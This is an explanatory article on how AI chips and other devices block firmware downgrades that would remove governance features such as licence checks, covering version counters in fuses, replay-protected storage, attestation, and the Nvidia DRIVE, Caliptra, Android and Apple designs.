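# Preventing Firmware Downgrades on AI Chips: Version Counters, Minimum Versions and Revocation Lists

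## What a firmware downgrade is and why a valid signature does not stop it

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A firmware downgrade, or rollback, replaces a device's firmware with an older version. Most downgrades are harmless, and some are useful, such as when a new version crashes and the owner wants the old one back. They become a problem when the new version contains something that the owner wants to remove and someone else wants to keep.

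Suppose the manufacturer of an AI chip in a data centre issues new firmware that checks for a valid licence from a regulator at startup and stops the chip from computing if there is none. The owner installs the update, and some months later the licence expires. Forging a licence or removing the check from the firmware would be hard. It is much easier to install last year's firmware, which the manufacturer signed and published before the check existed. The chip then starts without a licence, because the old version doesn't check for one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (James Petrie, 2024) proposes a licensing scheme of this kind and lists this downgrade among the ways around it.

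The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips to stop smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Act is one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, and that Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman the company could implement it. A House committee's text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism". A mechanism in firmware is effective only if nobody can remove it by reinstalling firmware that lacks it. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes roll-back protection as "a critical component to firmware-based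 regulations changing over time".

### What the signature check covers

To sign firmware, the manufacturer computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It then uses a secret private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can make one without the private key. The chip carries the public key, or a hash of it, from the factory.

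Secure boot puts this check into the start-up process. The first code to run is fixed in the chip, and it checks the next stage before handing over control. That stage checks the one after it, and so on. Tamas Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a scheme for the chip designer Arm in which the boot loader (the small program that loads the rest) recomputes the hash of the new image, validates the signature, and reads attached data that gives the image's size and version. If the owner has edited out the licence check, the hash no longer matches and the chip will not start the image.

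Last year's firmware passes all of this because its hash still matches and its signature is the manufacturer's own. The check uses only the image, the signature and the public key, and none of these has changed, so the result is the same as it was last year. A valid signature proves who issued the code and that nobody has altered it since. The old file can't show whether the manufacturer still wants that code to run, because the manufacturer wrote the file before deciding to withdraw it.

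Nvidia had a similar problem in 2021 with the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card it sold with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia relied on signature checks to stop people from removing the limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that the company then accidentally released a development driver without the complete limiter code. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and nothing in it made it expire, so miners on Windows could keep using it indefinitely. This case involved a driver rather than firmware, and a newer release rather than an older one (no earlier driver for that card lacked the limiter). But a chip accepts last year's firmware for the same reason, because a signature stays valid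 even after the manufacturer no longer wants the software used.

### A number that says which versions are too old

The chip therefore needs a second check, usually a comparison of version numbers. Each image carries a security version number, *s*, and the chip stores the lowest version it will accept, *m*. The chip starts the image only if the signature is valid and *s* ≥ *m*. Once a new image is installed and working, the chip can raise *m* to match the image's *s*, and *m* never decreases.

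The security version is separate from the release version, the familiar number that changes with every release. Suppose last year's firmware is release 8.2, with security version 3. Release 9.0 adds the licence check and has security version 4. Release 9.1 only improves performance, so it stays at 4. A chip whose stored minimum is 4 will refuse release 8.2, but its owner can still go from 9.1 back to 9.0 if 9.1 has a bug. Ban gives this as a reason for keeping the two numbers separate, because the manufacturer can block dangerous downgrades while still allowing some harmless ones. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires a device to reject every version earlier than the one it has installed.

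The security version number has to be in the signed part of the image, or the owner could write a higher number into the old file. It also doesn't block a downgrade until someone raises it. Under Ban's rule, the manufacturer must raise the security version when a release fixes a security flaw. Adding a licence check doesn't fix a flaw, so a manufacturer that followed the rule could add the check in release 9.0 and leave the security version at 3. The chip would then accept a downgrade to 8.2 even though its rollback protection was working correctly. To prevent this, someone has to require that the number also go up when a release adds a governance feature (a function that enforces or verifies a rule on how people use the chip).

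The test also checks only the firmware's version number. *Firmware Rollback Protections*, a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, points out that a manufacturer can go back to old firmware by repackaging it under a new version number. This is useful after a bad update, but it means that the protection restricts the chip's owner and not whoever holds the signing key.

### Memory that cannot be rewound

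The stored minimum prevents downgrades only if the chip keeps it where the owner cannot restore an old value. Suppose the chip keeps *m* in ordinary flash memory on the circuit board. Last year, when *m* was 3, the owner copied the whole contents of that memory to a disk. Now *m* is 4. The owner writes the old copy back, which resets *m* to 3, and reinstalls release 8.2. The chip accepts the release because its security version, 3, meets the stored minimum.

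Encrypting or signing the stored record does not help, because the old record is also genuine. *Memoir*, a paper by Parno, Lorch and colleagues on protecting the stored state of software modules, describes such an old snapshot as "internally consistent and cryptographically sound", but a module that runs from it ignores everything that has happened since. In the paper's example, an attacker rewinds the state of a password checker to undo a password change. Petrie calls restoring old flash memory contents in this way a replay attack. *Memoir* calls the same thing a rollback attack and keeps "replay" for resending an old message.

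An offline chip cannot detect a downgrade if its owner can restore all of its stored data to last year's values and controls every signal that reaches it. What the chip does at start-up depends on its fixed circuits, its stored data and those signals, so it will do what it did last year. A clock helps only if the owner cannot set it. *RFC 9124*, a 2022 standard on firmware updates from the Internet Engineering Task Force, warns that an old update can pass as new on a device with a flawed source of time.

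So at least one piece of the chip's memory has to move in one direction only. With such a counter, Parno and colleagues explain, a module can detect stale data: each time it saves its state it raises the counter and writes the new value into the saved copy, and on the next start it compares the two. An old copy carries an old value, and the mismatch exposes it. (The method is brittle. If the machine crashes after raising the counter and before saving the data, no saved copy will ever match again, and the module is stuck.)

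Firmware versions change far less often than a program's data, which makes rollback easier to prevent. The Arm specification that Ban cites requires a counter that only trusted code can raise and nothing can lower. The counter must keep its value without power for the life of the device. It must also stop at its maximum, because if it rolled over to zero, the chip would accept every old version again. Chip makers often build such counters from fuses, which are bits that can be changed only once.

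### Asking the chip what it runs

The other solution is to have an outside party, called the verifier, check which firmware the chip runs. The chip produces an attestation, a signed report that states its identity and its firmware, and the verifier checks the report and decides whether to trust the chip. The verifier might be a cloud customer, the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip's owner must not be able to extract the key that signs the report, because an owner with the key could forge any report.

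An owner could pass off an old report as current by recording a good one in March, downgrading in April and handing over the March report in May. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation, describes the usual remedy. The verifier sends the chip an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in what it signs. If the report contains the right nonce, the chip must have signed it after the verifier sent the nonce. A value inside the report may still be older than the signature, so the chip has to measure its firmware again or store the measurement securely.

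Petrie wants the report to include the chip's stored minimum version as well as the version it is running. A chip can run release 9.0 while its minimum is still 3. If the report gave only the running version, a reader could not tell that the owner could still go back to 8.2.

Attestation lets the verifier check which firmware the chip is running, but does not by itself keep the old firmware from starting. It gives the verifier leverage when the owner needs something the verifier can withhold, such as network access or a new licence. An owner who only wants to run the chip in a closed building can ignore the request for attestation.

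### When the owner is the attacker

Engineers developed most downgrade protections to protect a device's owner. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* describes the usual case for connected devices. After a manufacturer fixes a flaw, an outside attacker reinstalls the older firmware and uses the flaw to take over the device, which is much easier than finding a new flaw in the current version. The owner, who is the victim, wants the update and wants the protection switched on, and usually keeps strangers away from the hardware.

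The owner of a chip with a governance feature may be the person who wants the downgrade. The owner has physical access to the chip, controls its power and network connection, can copy its external memory, and has as much time as the project allows. Cars pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Wilde and colleagues count the vehicle's owner among their attackers, because a driver may want to bypass a software speed limit or get a paywalled feature without paying. For AI chips, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent the mechanism, which can include an ordinary company evading a regulation.

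Which defences work depends on who the attacker is. The IETF's update standard considers a device that has been offline for a long time and receives firmware that is newer than its own but already out of date. If the attacker is on the network, the device can show the user an expiry date and ask for confirmation. That is pointless if the user is the attacker, so the standard suggests an online check instead, for example with a trusted timestamp server. The standard does not cover physical attacks. It also treats changing a device's behaviour without its owner's approval as a threat, and gives the example of a manufacturer's update that removes a feature the owner paid for. To the owner, a licence check added by an update looks much like that.

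The ordinary tools can still help against a chip's owner. The version check works the same way whoever holds the chip, but the storage for the version number and keys has to withstand an attacker with a laboratory. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the proposals, describes the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state in possession of the chips as substantial but narrowing.

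### Blocking the way back does not push anyone forward

If the data centre's owner hears what release 9.0 contains and never installs it, the chip keeps running release 8.2, with security version 3 and a stored minimum of 3. No downgrade has taken place, so downgrade prevention does not apply. The manufacturer can raise the security version in every later release, but this has no effect on a chip that never installs them.

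The same gap lets an owner choose among the newer releases, because any genuine image at or above the stored minimum will start. Suppose release 9.0, at security version 4, has a flaw that lets people skip the licence check, and release 9.2 fixes it and moves to security version 5. A chip whose minimum is still 4 can run the flawed release indefinitely, and a chip whose minimum is 3 can upgrade to it. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly before it goes out and, if a flaw still turns up, instructing owners to update and raise the minimum, which works only on owners who comply.

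The problem is small for chips that have not left the factory, since the manufacturer can load the new firmware and set the minimum version before sale. The counter does not make owners of chips already sold install the update, so something else has to. Petrie suggests a legal duty to update or, failing that, requiring owners to update if they want easier approval for future chip purchases or want to keep their warranty.

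CNAS proposes a security module on the chip that blocks operation unless the firmware and any applicable licence are up to date, so users would have "no choice but to update". This is a much stronger power than downgrade prevention. The module has to be in the chip before any dispute begins, and it needs a trustworthy way to determine what counts as up to date, which again raises the question of clocks and outside contact. It can also stop a chip whose owner has simply not updated it, whereas a version counter would let that chip keep running.

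Manufacturers have three main ways to block firmware downgrades. An anti-rollback counter is a stored number, often kept in fuses, that can only increase, and the chip rejects firmware with a lower version number. A minimum-version policy sets the lowest security version that a device, server or verifier will accept, so it can be enforced outside the chip as well as on it. A revocation list is a signed list of specific firmware images, keys or component generations that devices must no longer accept. It lets a manufacturer block one bad release without blocking the releases before and after it.

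## Version counters stored in one-time-programmable fuses

Fuses suit anti-rollback counters because programming one physically changes the chip, and no command can reverse the change. An electronic fuse, or eFuse, is a thin strip of metal or silicon inside the chip. To program it, the chip sends a strong current through the strip, which pushes the conducting material along until the connection fails. A sensing circuit reads an intact strip as 0 and a broken one as 1. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage creates a permanent conducting path through it. With either type, a bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back. The Xbox 360 and the Nintendo Switch both use fuses to block downgrades.

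*From Specification to Silicon* (2026), an article by the memory vendor eMemory published by Design & Reuse, warns that anyone with an electron microscope can see which eFuses on a chip are blown. That is a serious weakness if the fuses hold a secret key. A version number isn't secret, so the chip's owner gains nothing by reading it. To downgrade the firmware, the owner would have to lower the number or get around the check that uses it.

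### One fuse per step

Ordinary binary numbers don't work well in fuses. Going from 3 to 4 in binary means changing 011 to 100, which clears two bits, and a fuse cannot be cleared. From 011, the chip can only burn the remaining fuse, which gives 111, or 7. A three-bit binary field can therefore advance at most three times, for example from 0 to 1 to 3 to 7.

Each advance of the counter has to burn at least one new fuse, so a counter with *N* fuses can advance at most *N* times. The simplest encoding that reaches this limit counts the burned fuses, so that 0001 means 1, 0011 means 2, 0111 means 3 and 1111 means 4. Engineers call this a thermometer code. It takes up a lot of space. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a chip that uses 255 fuses for a value that would fit into eight bits of ordinary memory.

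Another Microchip product, described in Microchip's *Anti-Rollback*, writes a complete version record into one-time memory and locks it each time the version increases. The start-up code looks for the record with the highest number. The version can jump from 3 to 40 in one step, but each step uses up a whole record. If a manufacturer switches the feature on but never writes the first record, the chip will start any firmware version.

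Fuses sometimes fail to burn, so designers add spares. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for an open security design called Caliptra, recommends using three fuses per step and counting the step if any of them reads as 1. It recommends this over a majority vote because a fuse is far more likely to stick at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. Ordinary error correction isn't suitable because it stores check bits calculated from the value, and some of those would have to return to 0 when the value changed.

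### The check at start-up

With *s* for the image's security version and *m* for the minimum in the fuses, the start-up check runs as follows:

1. Copy the firmware image into memory that untrusted software and devices cannot change.
2. Verify the manufacturer's signature, and stop if it is invalid.
3. Read *s* from the signed part of the image.
4. Read *m* from the fuses.
5. If *s* < *m*, refuse the image and go to a recovery procedure.
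6. If *s* ≥ *m*, accept the image.
7. If *s* > *m* and the rules for advancing allow it, burn fuses to raise *m*, but never above *s*.

Arm's secure boot guide (2020) requires the copy in step 1 because someone could otherwise swap the image between the check and the start. The recovery procedure in step 5 has to follow the same rules, including rollback protection. If it didn't, an owner could deliberately make the normal start fail and load the old firmware as a "recovery" image.

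A customer raised this worry about alternative start-up routes on chip maker Texas Instruments' support forum. AM64x chips can start from several sources, which is useful for reviving a dead board, and the customer asked whether an attacker could use one of these sources to load old software. An employee answered that each image's signed certificate contains a software revision number, and that authentication fails if that number is lower than the value in the fuses.

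### When to advance the counter

Step 7 determines how long the old firmware remains usable. PSA Certified (2023) recognises two methods in its security model, and MITRE describes the same two in its guide.

In an automatic advance, the boot ROM (start-up code fixed in the chip) raises the counter to a newer image's version as soon as that image passes all the secure boot checks. RS-Key, a firmware project for Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, documents a 48-step counter that works this way. An attacker has no period in which to restore the older version. But the checks only establish that the image is genuine. If its network driver turns out to be broken an hour after a successful start, the owner cannot return to the previous version and has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new one. As a small exception, PSA Certified allows a boot ROM to leave the counter unchanged after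 a crash and fall back to the last good version, provided it can tell a crash from an intentional restart.

When the counter advances on command, a management service sends the device an authenticated message once it has checked that the new version works. Until the message arrives, the device will start either the old version or the new one. PSA Certified accepts that this leaves the device open to illegitimate downgrades for longer, and that an attacker can interfere by blocking the message. An attacker who owns the chip may only need to unplug a network cable to do so.

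An attacker who forged the command could also set the counter above every existing firmware version, leaving the device with nothing it could start. Arm therefore requires the sender's authentication to be at least as strong as the firmware signature, and the device must act on each command only once. No remote command may raise the counter above the highest version already on the device.

Many designs compromise by testing the new firmware before raising the counter. Arm's examples range from a watchdog timer, which detects whether the firmware has stopped responding, to a test of the network connection and the update system. Ban points out that such a test may require a second restart, because the counter can rise only after the new firmware has run and passed.

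Slides from Arm (2021) describe a design in which the update software marks a new image as accepted after a trial, using a separate data record, and the start-up code raises the counter at the next restart. The start-up code checks that record with a checksum, which catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes, and the slides do not specify who should sign it. An owner who could edit the record could keep the new firmware on trial indefinitely and remain able to downgrade. Arm's 2020 guide requires the counter to catch up with the image "eventually" but sets no deadline.

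A power cut while a device is raising its counter usually does little harm. With one fuse per step, an interrupted burn can never lower the counter, and in Caliptra the chip completes the burn at the next start. The greater risk is raising the counter before the new image is safely stored, because a power cut in between would leave the device with only firmware that it had to refuse. PSA Certified therefore says that a device should never set the counter above the version of the newest image available to it. Where there is enough memory, it also recommends keeping two copies of the firmware so that one can always start.

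### Nvidia DRIVE: factory fuses plus field fuses

Nvidia calls the rollback protection on DRIVE, its computing platform for cars, "ratcheting". Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, from the documentation of an older release, gives the fuse fields in full, and the sizes below come from it. Nvidia still describes the mechanism in the same terms for the newer release 7.0.3.

For Nvidia's own early start-up firmware, the chip has two sets of fuses. Nvidia burns the factory set on its production line, and no software can change it afterwards. This set has seven bits and holds an ordinary binary number from 0 to 127, which works because Nvidia writes the value there rather than counting up in the field. The field set has 32 bits in thermometer code, which the device can burn after sale. The chip adds the two values to get its minimum:

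*m* = factory value + field value

Suppose a chip leaves the factory with a value of 2, and its field fuses have since advanced three times. Its minimum is now 5, so it rejects firmware with version 4. If Nvidia raises the factory value to 5 for new chips, those chips start with the same minimum and all 32 field fuses unused. Without the factory fuses, every new chip would have to use up field fuses to block firmware with flaws that Nvidia had fixed before making the chip.

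The device manufacturer, such as a carmaker, decides whether to allow field updates. To allow them, it must first burn an opt-in fuse, though Nvidia notes that only software enforces this requirement. The boot software can then burn fuses to raise the counter. DRIVE can hold two copies of the start-up firmware, and the boot software raises the counter only to the lower of their versions so that both copies can still start. If the manufacturer has also burned a security-mode fuse, the boot software blocks further burning before it hands over to the operating system. This stops malicious software from raising the counter too far and disabling the device.

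Nvidia's fuses cover the manufacturer's own software less directly. A counter protects one configuration file, which lists the minimum versions for the rest of the manufacturer's start-up firmware. This saves fuses, because one counter can enforce many minimum versions. The protection depends on the configuration file being genuine and current, since an old copy would restore all the old minimums at once.

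The documentation also describes two kinds of version check. In a loader-enforced check, the program that loads an image checks the image's version before starting it. In a self-enforced check, the image starts and then compares its own version with the fuses. For the firmware of some of the chip's small controllers, Nvidia listed only the self-enforced kind and left the loader's check "to be determined". A self-enforced check is weak protection for a governance feature because it runs inside the old image that the owner wants to use. It works only if Nvidia had already built the check into that image and the image has no flaw that lets someone skip it.

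### Caliptra: only the boot ROM burns fuses

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block of circuits and code that sits inside a larger chip, checks firmware and signs attestation reports. The version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. It also lists commitments from Google and Microsoft to use Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and from AMD to use it in its server products.

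The specification provides a 128-bit fuse field for the security version of Caliptra's own firmware and another for the chip's manifest, a signed list that covers the chip's other firmware. Each of Caliptra's internal counters must be able to count to at least 64. Chip makers can add 32-bit fields for individual components, and components that always update together can share a field.

Only code in ROM may burn any of these fuses. It does so before updatable firmware gets control, and only a signed image or manifest can trigger a burn. Someone who takes over the running firmware therefore cannot advance the counter to a value of their choice. The chip's owner can't either, except by installing a release the manufacturer has signed.

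Each release of an individual component can carry both its own security version and the minimum version to burn into the chip's fuses. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a release at version 10 sets a minimum of 7, so the owner can still go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. Once the manufacturer trusts version 10, it can publish a release with a higher minimum. This form of delayed advance needs no network command because the instruction is in the signed firmware, but an owner can avoid it by not installing the later release. For Caliptra's own firmware and the main manifest, the ROM instead raises the fuses to match the new image's version.

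If a manufacturer sets the minimum version too high by mistake, nobody can lower it, so the manufacturer has to publish a new release with a version at or above that minimum. The minimum still applies if the chip is resold.

Caliptra's attestation certificates include both the version of the running firmware and the minimum in the fuses, which is the combination Petrie asked for.

Caliptra has an "anti-rollback disable" fuse that stops it from rejecting old versions, because some companies prefer to manage downgrades with a separate security chip. Burning this fuse permanently removes the protection that the other fuses provide. The rollback specification warns against ever setting it on a production device, but the fuse map in the 2025 specification lists it as programmable either in the factory or in the field. Chip makers have to control who may program fuses in the field, but CHIPS Alliance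 lets them decide how, so a regulator relying on Caliptra would need to know what each chip maker had done. The attestation measurements include the state of the disable fuse, so a verifier that checks it can refuse any chip where the fuse has been burned.

### How long the fuses last

A counter made of fuses eventually runs out. If a chip has *N* fuses, uses *r* of them for each step and advances *a* times a year, the counter lasts ⌊*N*/*r*⌋/*a* years, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 64 fuses, one per step, and four advances a year, the counter lasts 16 years. With three fuses per step, the same 64 fuses allow 21 steps, which last just over five years.

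The table applies the rate of four advances a year to some of the counters described above.

| Counter | Fuse bits | Steps | Years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia DRIVE, field set for early start-up firmware | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| RP2350, as RS-Key describes it | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| Microchip thermometer counter | 255 | 255 | about 64 |
| Caliptra component field, three fuses per step | 32 | 10 | 2.5 |

Four advances a year is fast. Caliptra's designers expect manufacturers to use the counter sparingly. The rate would rise if a regulator required an advance for every new governance feature and every fix to one, as well as for ordinary security flaws. Arm asks for at least 64 values in each counter that protects trusted firmware, and tells designers to make sure the fuses last for the product's lifetime.

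When the fuses run out, the chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum it can store. Earlier versions remain blocked, but the manufacturer can no longer block that version or any later one. If the last fuse sets the minimum to 64 and release 64 turns out to have a flaw that disables the licence check, the owner can keep going back to release 64 for as long as the chip works.

A misnumbered release can also use up the fuses early. On a chip that automatically raises its counter to match the image's version number, numbering a release 60 instead of 6 burns 54 extra steps. Caliptra has a separate fuse field that sets a maximum version for the main manifest, which can limit such mistakes.

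### Keeping the number somewhere else

Fuses take up space on the chip and cannot be reset, so some devices keep the minimum version in rewritable memory. The simplest option is flash memory inside the chip that only the start-up code can write to. The minimum version can then be raised many more times, and the manufacturer can lower it after a mistake. PSA Certified permits such a reset through an authenticated message or a factory-reset mode. Arm says any reset mechanism must be at least as secure as the firmware signature, because whoever can trigger it can bring back the old firmware. Arm also warns that this kind of memory protects against low-skilled physical attackers, but not against a software flaw that lets someone write an old value.

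Phones and many small computers have another option, a replay-protected partition in their flash storage. The factory gives the processor and the storage chip a shared secret key. The storage chip counts every write to the partition and accepts a write only if it includes the current count and a code calculated with the key. If the owner records a write and sends it again later, the storage chip rejects it because the count is out of date. For reads, the processor sends a nonce, a number used only once, with each request. It can detect an old reply because the nonce doesn't match.

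This arrangement depends on the storage chip keeping its count and the processor keeping the key secret. Anyone who gets the key can write a lower minimum, since only the count of writes has to go up. If the owner replaces the storage chip, the processor can detect the swap because the new chip lacks the key. The device must then refuse to start. If its firmware instead treats the new chip as a factory-fresh part and sets it up, the minimum goes back to zero.

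A third place to store the counter is a separate security chip, most commonly a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many PCs and servers use to store keys and measurements of the firmware. A TPM can hold a counter that its commands can raise but not lower, and the owner cannot simply copy its internal memory out and back in. The weak point is the connection to the main processor. An owner could replace the TPM with another that has a lower counter, so Arm requires the manufacturer to pair an external security chip cryptographically with the processor. The two must also encrypt any data they exchange over exposed wires. Arm's *Base Boot Security Requirements* (2025) added a requirement on attacks against the wires between a TPM and the processor, and a rule on rollback attacks through firmware updates.

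CHIPS Alliance is sceptical of external security chips for the same reason. It notes that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass one by inserting a device into the connection, and considers a root of trust inside the main chip much harder to defeat. A governance feature needs that stronger protection because its likely attacker owns the circuit board.

A chip can also combine a small internal counter with a large external table that lists the minimum version of every component. The chip authenticates the table with a key that never leaves the chip and, as in *Memoir*, uses the counter's value to detect an old copy. This protects any number of components with one counter, but the counter has to advance each time any entry changes, which would use up fuses quickly. Arm adds that the design works poorly when flash is erased or corrupted. If the only current copy of the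 table is lost, the chip can't accept an older one without allowing the downgrades that the counter is meant to prevent.

### What physical access makes possible

An owner with physical access to the chip can try to stop the counter from advancing, disrupt the version check, or replace the code that performs the check.

Burning a fuse requires suitable electrical conditions, so Nvidia's boot software first checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is out of range, the software continues starting without burning the fuse and tries again at the next boot. This is sensible for a car, which should still start in cold weather. But a data centre's owner controls the power and cooling, and could keep a chip outside those ranges so that its minimum version never advances. A stricter chip would not run new firmware until it had burned the fuse and read it back. This would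 prevent the owner from blocking the update, but it would also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. A verifier can also check the minimum version in the attestation report and reject a chip if that version has not advanced.

The version comparison is a short calculation, and a brief electrical disturbance at the right moment can disrupt it by making the processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value. Engineers call this fault injection or glitching. CHIPS Alliance lists it as a threat to the version data in Caliptra's fuses and assumes an attacker who is proficient rather than expert. It proposes adding circuitry that monitors the chip's environment. The specification excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

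Raspberry Pi tested such defences in public by offering a prize for extracting a secret from the RP2350's one-time memory. *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip. The chip had glitch detectors and start-up code hardened against faults. Afterwards, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of how well the detectors worked and concluded that laser equipment for these attacks was cheaper and simpler than it had thought. Arm's 2020 guide recommends random delays during start-up and suggests that they make precisely timed attacks infeasible. That claim looks too strong, because a team hired by Raspberry Pi found that an attacker could measure the random delays on its chip.

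These results suggest that a version check needs testing by people with physical access to the hardware, but they don't show how hard the same attacks would be on a large AI chip, since the RP2350 is a small, cheap microcontroller. A fault that gets an old image past the comparison doesn't change the fuses, so the attacker has to repeat it at each restart, on every chip. That effort might be acceptable to someone with ten stolen chips, but much less so to the operator of ten thousand.

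The check also has to run in code that the owner cannot replace. Suppose the boot ROM verifies only signatures, and the next program, the boot loader, compares versions. The owner can install an old boot loader that lacks this comparison. Its signature is valid, so the ROM starts it, and it loads old firmware without checking the counter. PSA Certified therefore requires the boot ROM to check the version of every image it verifies, and recommends that each later stage do the same for the next. If a manufacturer adds a version check to a later stage, it must also raise that stage's minimum version, or the owner can reinstall an older copy that lacks the check.

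The manufacturer cannot repair fixed code after the chip leaves the factory. Raspberry Pi had no remedy on existing chips for two of the weaknesses that the competition exposed, and expected to fix them in a later hardware revision. Arm advises designers to keep the fixed code as small as possible and put everything else in updatable stages.

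## Who sets the minimum version, and where it is enforced

The manufacturer usually chooses the minimum version and decides when to raise it, because it signs the firmware and the new minimum arrives inside a signed image. The minimum can be enforced by the device, a server or an outside verifier. Android phones block older firmware from starting, Apple's server does not approve its installation, and AMD and Intel let verifiers decide whether to trust a device that runs it. An owner's options for going back to an old version are very different in each case.

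### On the device: Android's rollback index

Android Verified Boot checks a phone's operating system before starting it, and its version check works the same way as one for firmware. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes the attack this check is meant to stop, in which an intruder who would lose access at the next restart installs an older, flawed version to gain permanent control. The rest of the design is based on the phone's owner being the victim.

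In Android, each signed record that describes part of the operating system contains a security version called a rollback index. A phone can have several of these records because its maker can let another company sign one part with that company's own key. The phone stores a minimum for each index and accepts a system only if every index meets its minimum. With stored minimums of 42 and 101, it accepts a system with indexes 43 and 103 but rejects one with 43 and 100.

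Many phones keep two copies of the operating system in separate areas called slots, and install an update into the slot they aren't using. According to Android's documentation, a locked phone should start up as follows:

1. The boot loader picks a slot and checks the signature on its main record against a key the phone already trusts.
2. It follows that record to any others, checking each signature with the key named in the main record.
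3. It compares every rollback index with the stored minimum. If any is too low, it rejects the slot and tries the other one.
4. If neither slot passes, the phone enters a repair mode.
5. If a slot passes, the boot loader raises the stored minimums where the rules allow and then starts the operating system.

On a phone with only one copy of the system, step 5 immediately raises the minimums to match that copy. A phone with two slots has to wait, because otherwise a broken update would leave it with no older system to go back to. Suppose the old system has index 42 and the update has 43. The minimum stays at 42 the first time the update starts. Once the update is known to work, the phone marks its slot as successful. The next restart raises the minimum to 43, after which the old system can no longer start.

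Android also describes a less strict rule for operating systems that let users choose to return to an earlier version. The boot loader raises each minimum version only as far as it can without preventing either slot from starting. The drawback is that it must verify both slots at every start. Nvidia's DRIVE platform limits increases in much the same way for its two copies of the start-up firmware.

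The phone maker chooses the index when it builds the system. If it forgets to set one, the index is 0 and never blocks anything. One example in the documentation sets the index for the part containing the kernel (the core of the operating system) to the timestamp of its latest security patch. Nobody then has to decide when to raise the index, but this also blocks the harmless downgrades that Ban wanted to preserve by keeping security versions separate from release versions. A timestamp would also be far too large for a counter that burns one fuse per step. Android's code handles the index as a 64-bit number and requires storage that reveals any tampering by the operating system. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes one arrangement, which stores the indexes in the replay-protected partition of the phone's flash storage.

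The owner of an Android phone may also be able to unlock it. Unlocking requires someone to be physically present, typically to confirm with the phone's buttons. It erases the user's data and sets every stored minimum to zero. An unlocked phone starts even if the software has a bad signature or an old index, but it must show a warning for at least ten seconds. Locking the phone again should also clear the stored minimums, so a phone can return to an old official release and then run it while locked.

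This is a reasonable trade-off for a phone. A thief who unlocks it gets an empty device, and an owner who wants different software can install it. But physical presence alone authorises the reset, and the owner of a data centre always has that. A chip maker that copied this design to protect a governance feature would have to remove the unlock function or put someone other than the owner in charge of it.

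### At an installation server: Apple's approvals

Apple's devices need the company's permission for each installation. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the procedure:

1. The device sends Apple's server a hash of each part of the software it wants to install, its own unique chip number, and a random nonce.
2. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions Apple currently permits.
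3. If they match, the server adds the chip number, signs the result and sends it back as an approval.
4. At each later start, the device checks that the approval carries Apple's signature and matches both the installed software and its own chip number.

Apple's server keeps a list of the versions it will sign, and this list sets the minimum version. When Apple stops signing an old version, no device can get a new approval for it. Apple does not have to update the devices or burn any fuses, and it can reverse the decision by signing the version again.

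The server can also block outdated versions that an on-device counter would accept. Apple's platform security guide of January 2026 gives the example of a computer that still has a minimum of 1 when the newest security version is 5. A counter would let that computer install version 2, because it has no record of versions 3 to 5. Apple's server has a record of all of them and can refuse anything except the newest. In the earlier example of a licence check with a flaw in release 9.0, a server could stop owners of older chips from upgrading to 9.0 and direct them to the fixed release, 9.2.

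Refusing approvals does not affect software that is already installed. The device keeps its approval and can check it without contacting Apple, so a phone whose owner never updates will keep starting the same version.

#### Why the random number matters

The chip number stops an owner from copying an approval from one device to another, but not from saving an approval and reusing it on the same device. Suppose an owner requests an approval while Apple still signs the old version, then tries to use the saved approval a year later. The signature is genuine, the hashes match the old software and the chip number is right. Only the nonce is wrong, because the device has generated a new one for this installation.

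iPhone owners did save approvals in this way, and called them SHSH blobs. On some phones, flaws in the software let them control the nonce. They could make the phone use the same number as before, and the saved approval then matched. Apple had stopped signing the old version, but it had no way to withdraw an approval it had already given. The phone's security processor needs its own approval with a separate nonce, so controlling one of the two numbers was not always enough.

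The nonce therefore has to be random, and the owner must be unable to choose it or bring back an old value. The same is true of the nonce that a verifier sends when requesting an attestation report from a chip, but the verifier generates that nonce itself, out of the owner's reach. In Apple's scheme, the nonce comes from the owner's device, so its protection depends on how well the device resists tampering by its owner.

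#### Who gets to opt out

Macs use the same server as iPhones, but their owners have more choice. In the default setting, Full Security, a Mac behaves like an iPhone and needs an approval made for that machine. In Reduced Security, it also accepts what Apple calls a global signature, which works on any Mac in that setting and never expires. The owner can therefore run older versions of macOS, and Apple acknowledges that this setting does not itself protect against rollback. A third setting, Permissive Security, lets owners run an operating system kernel they built themselves.

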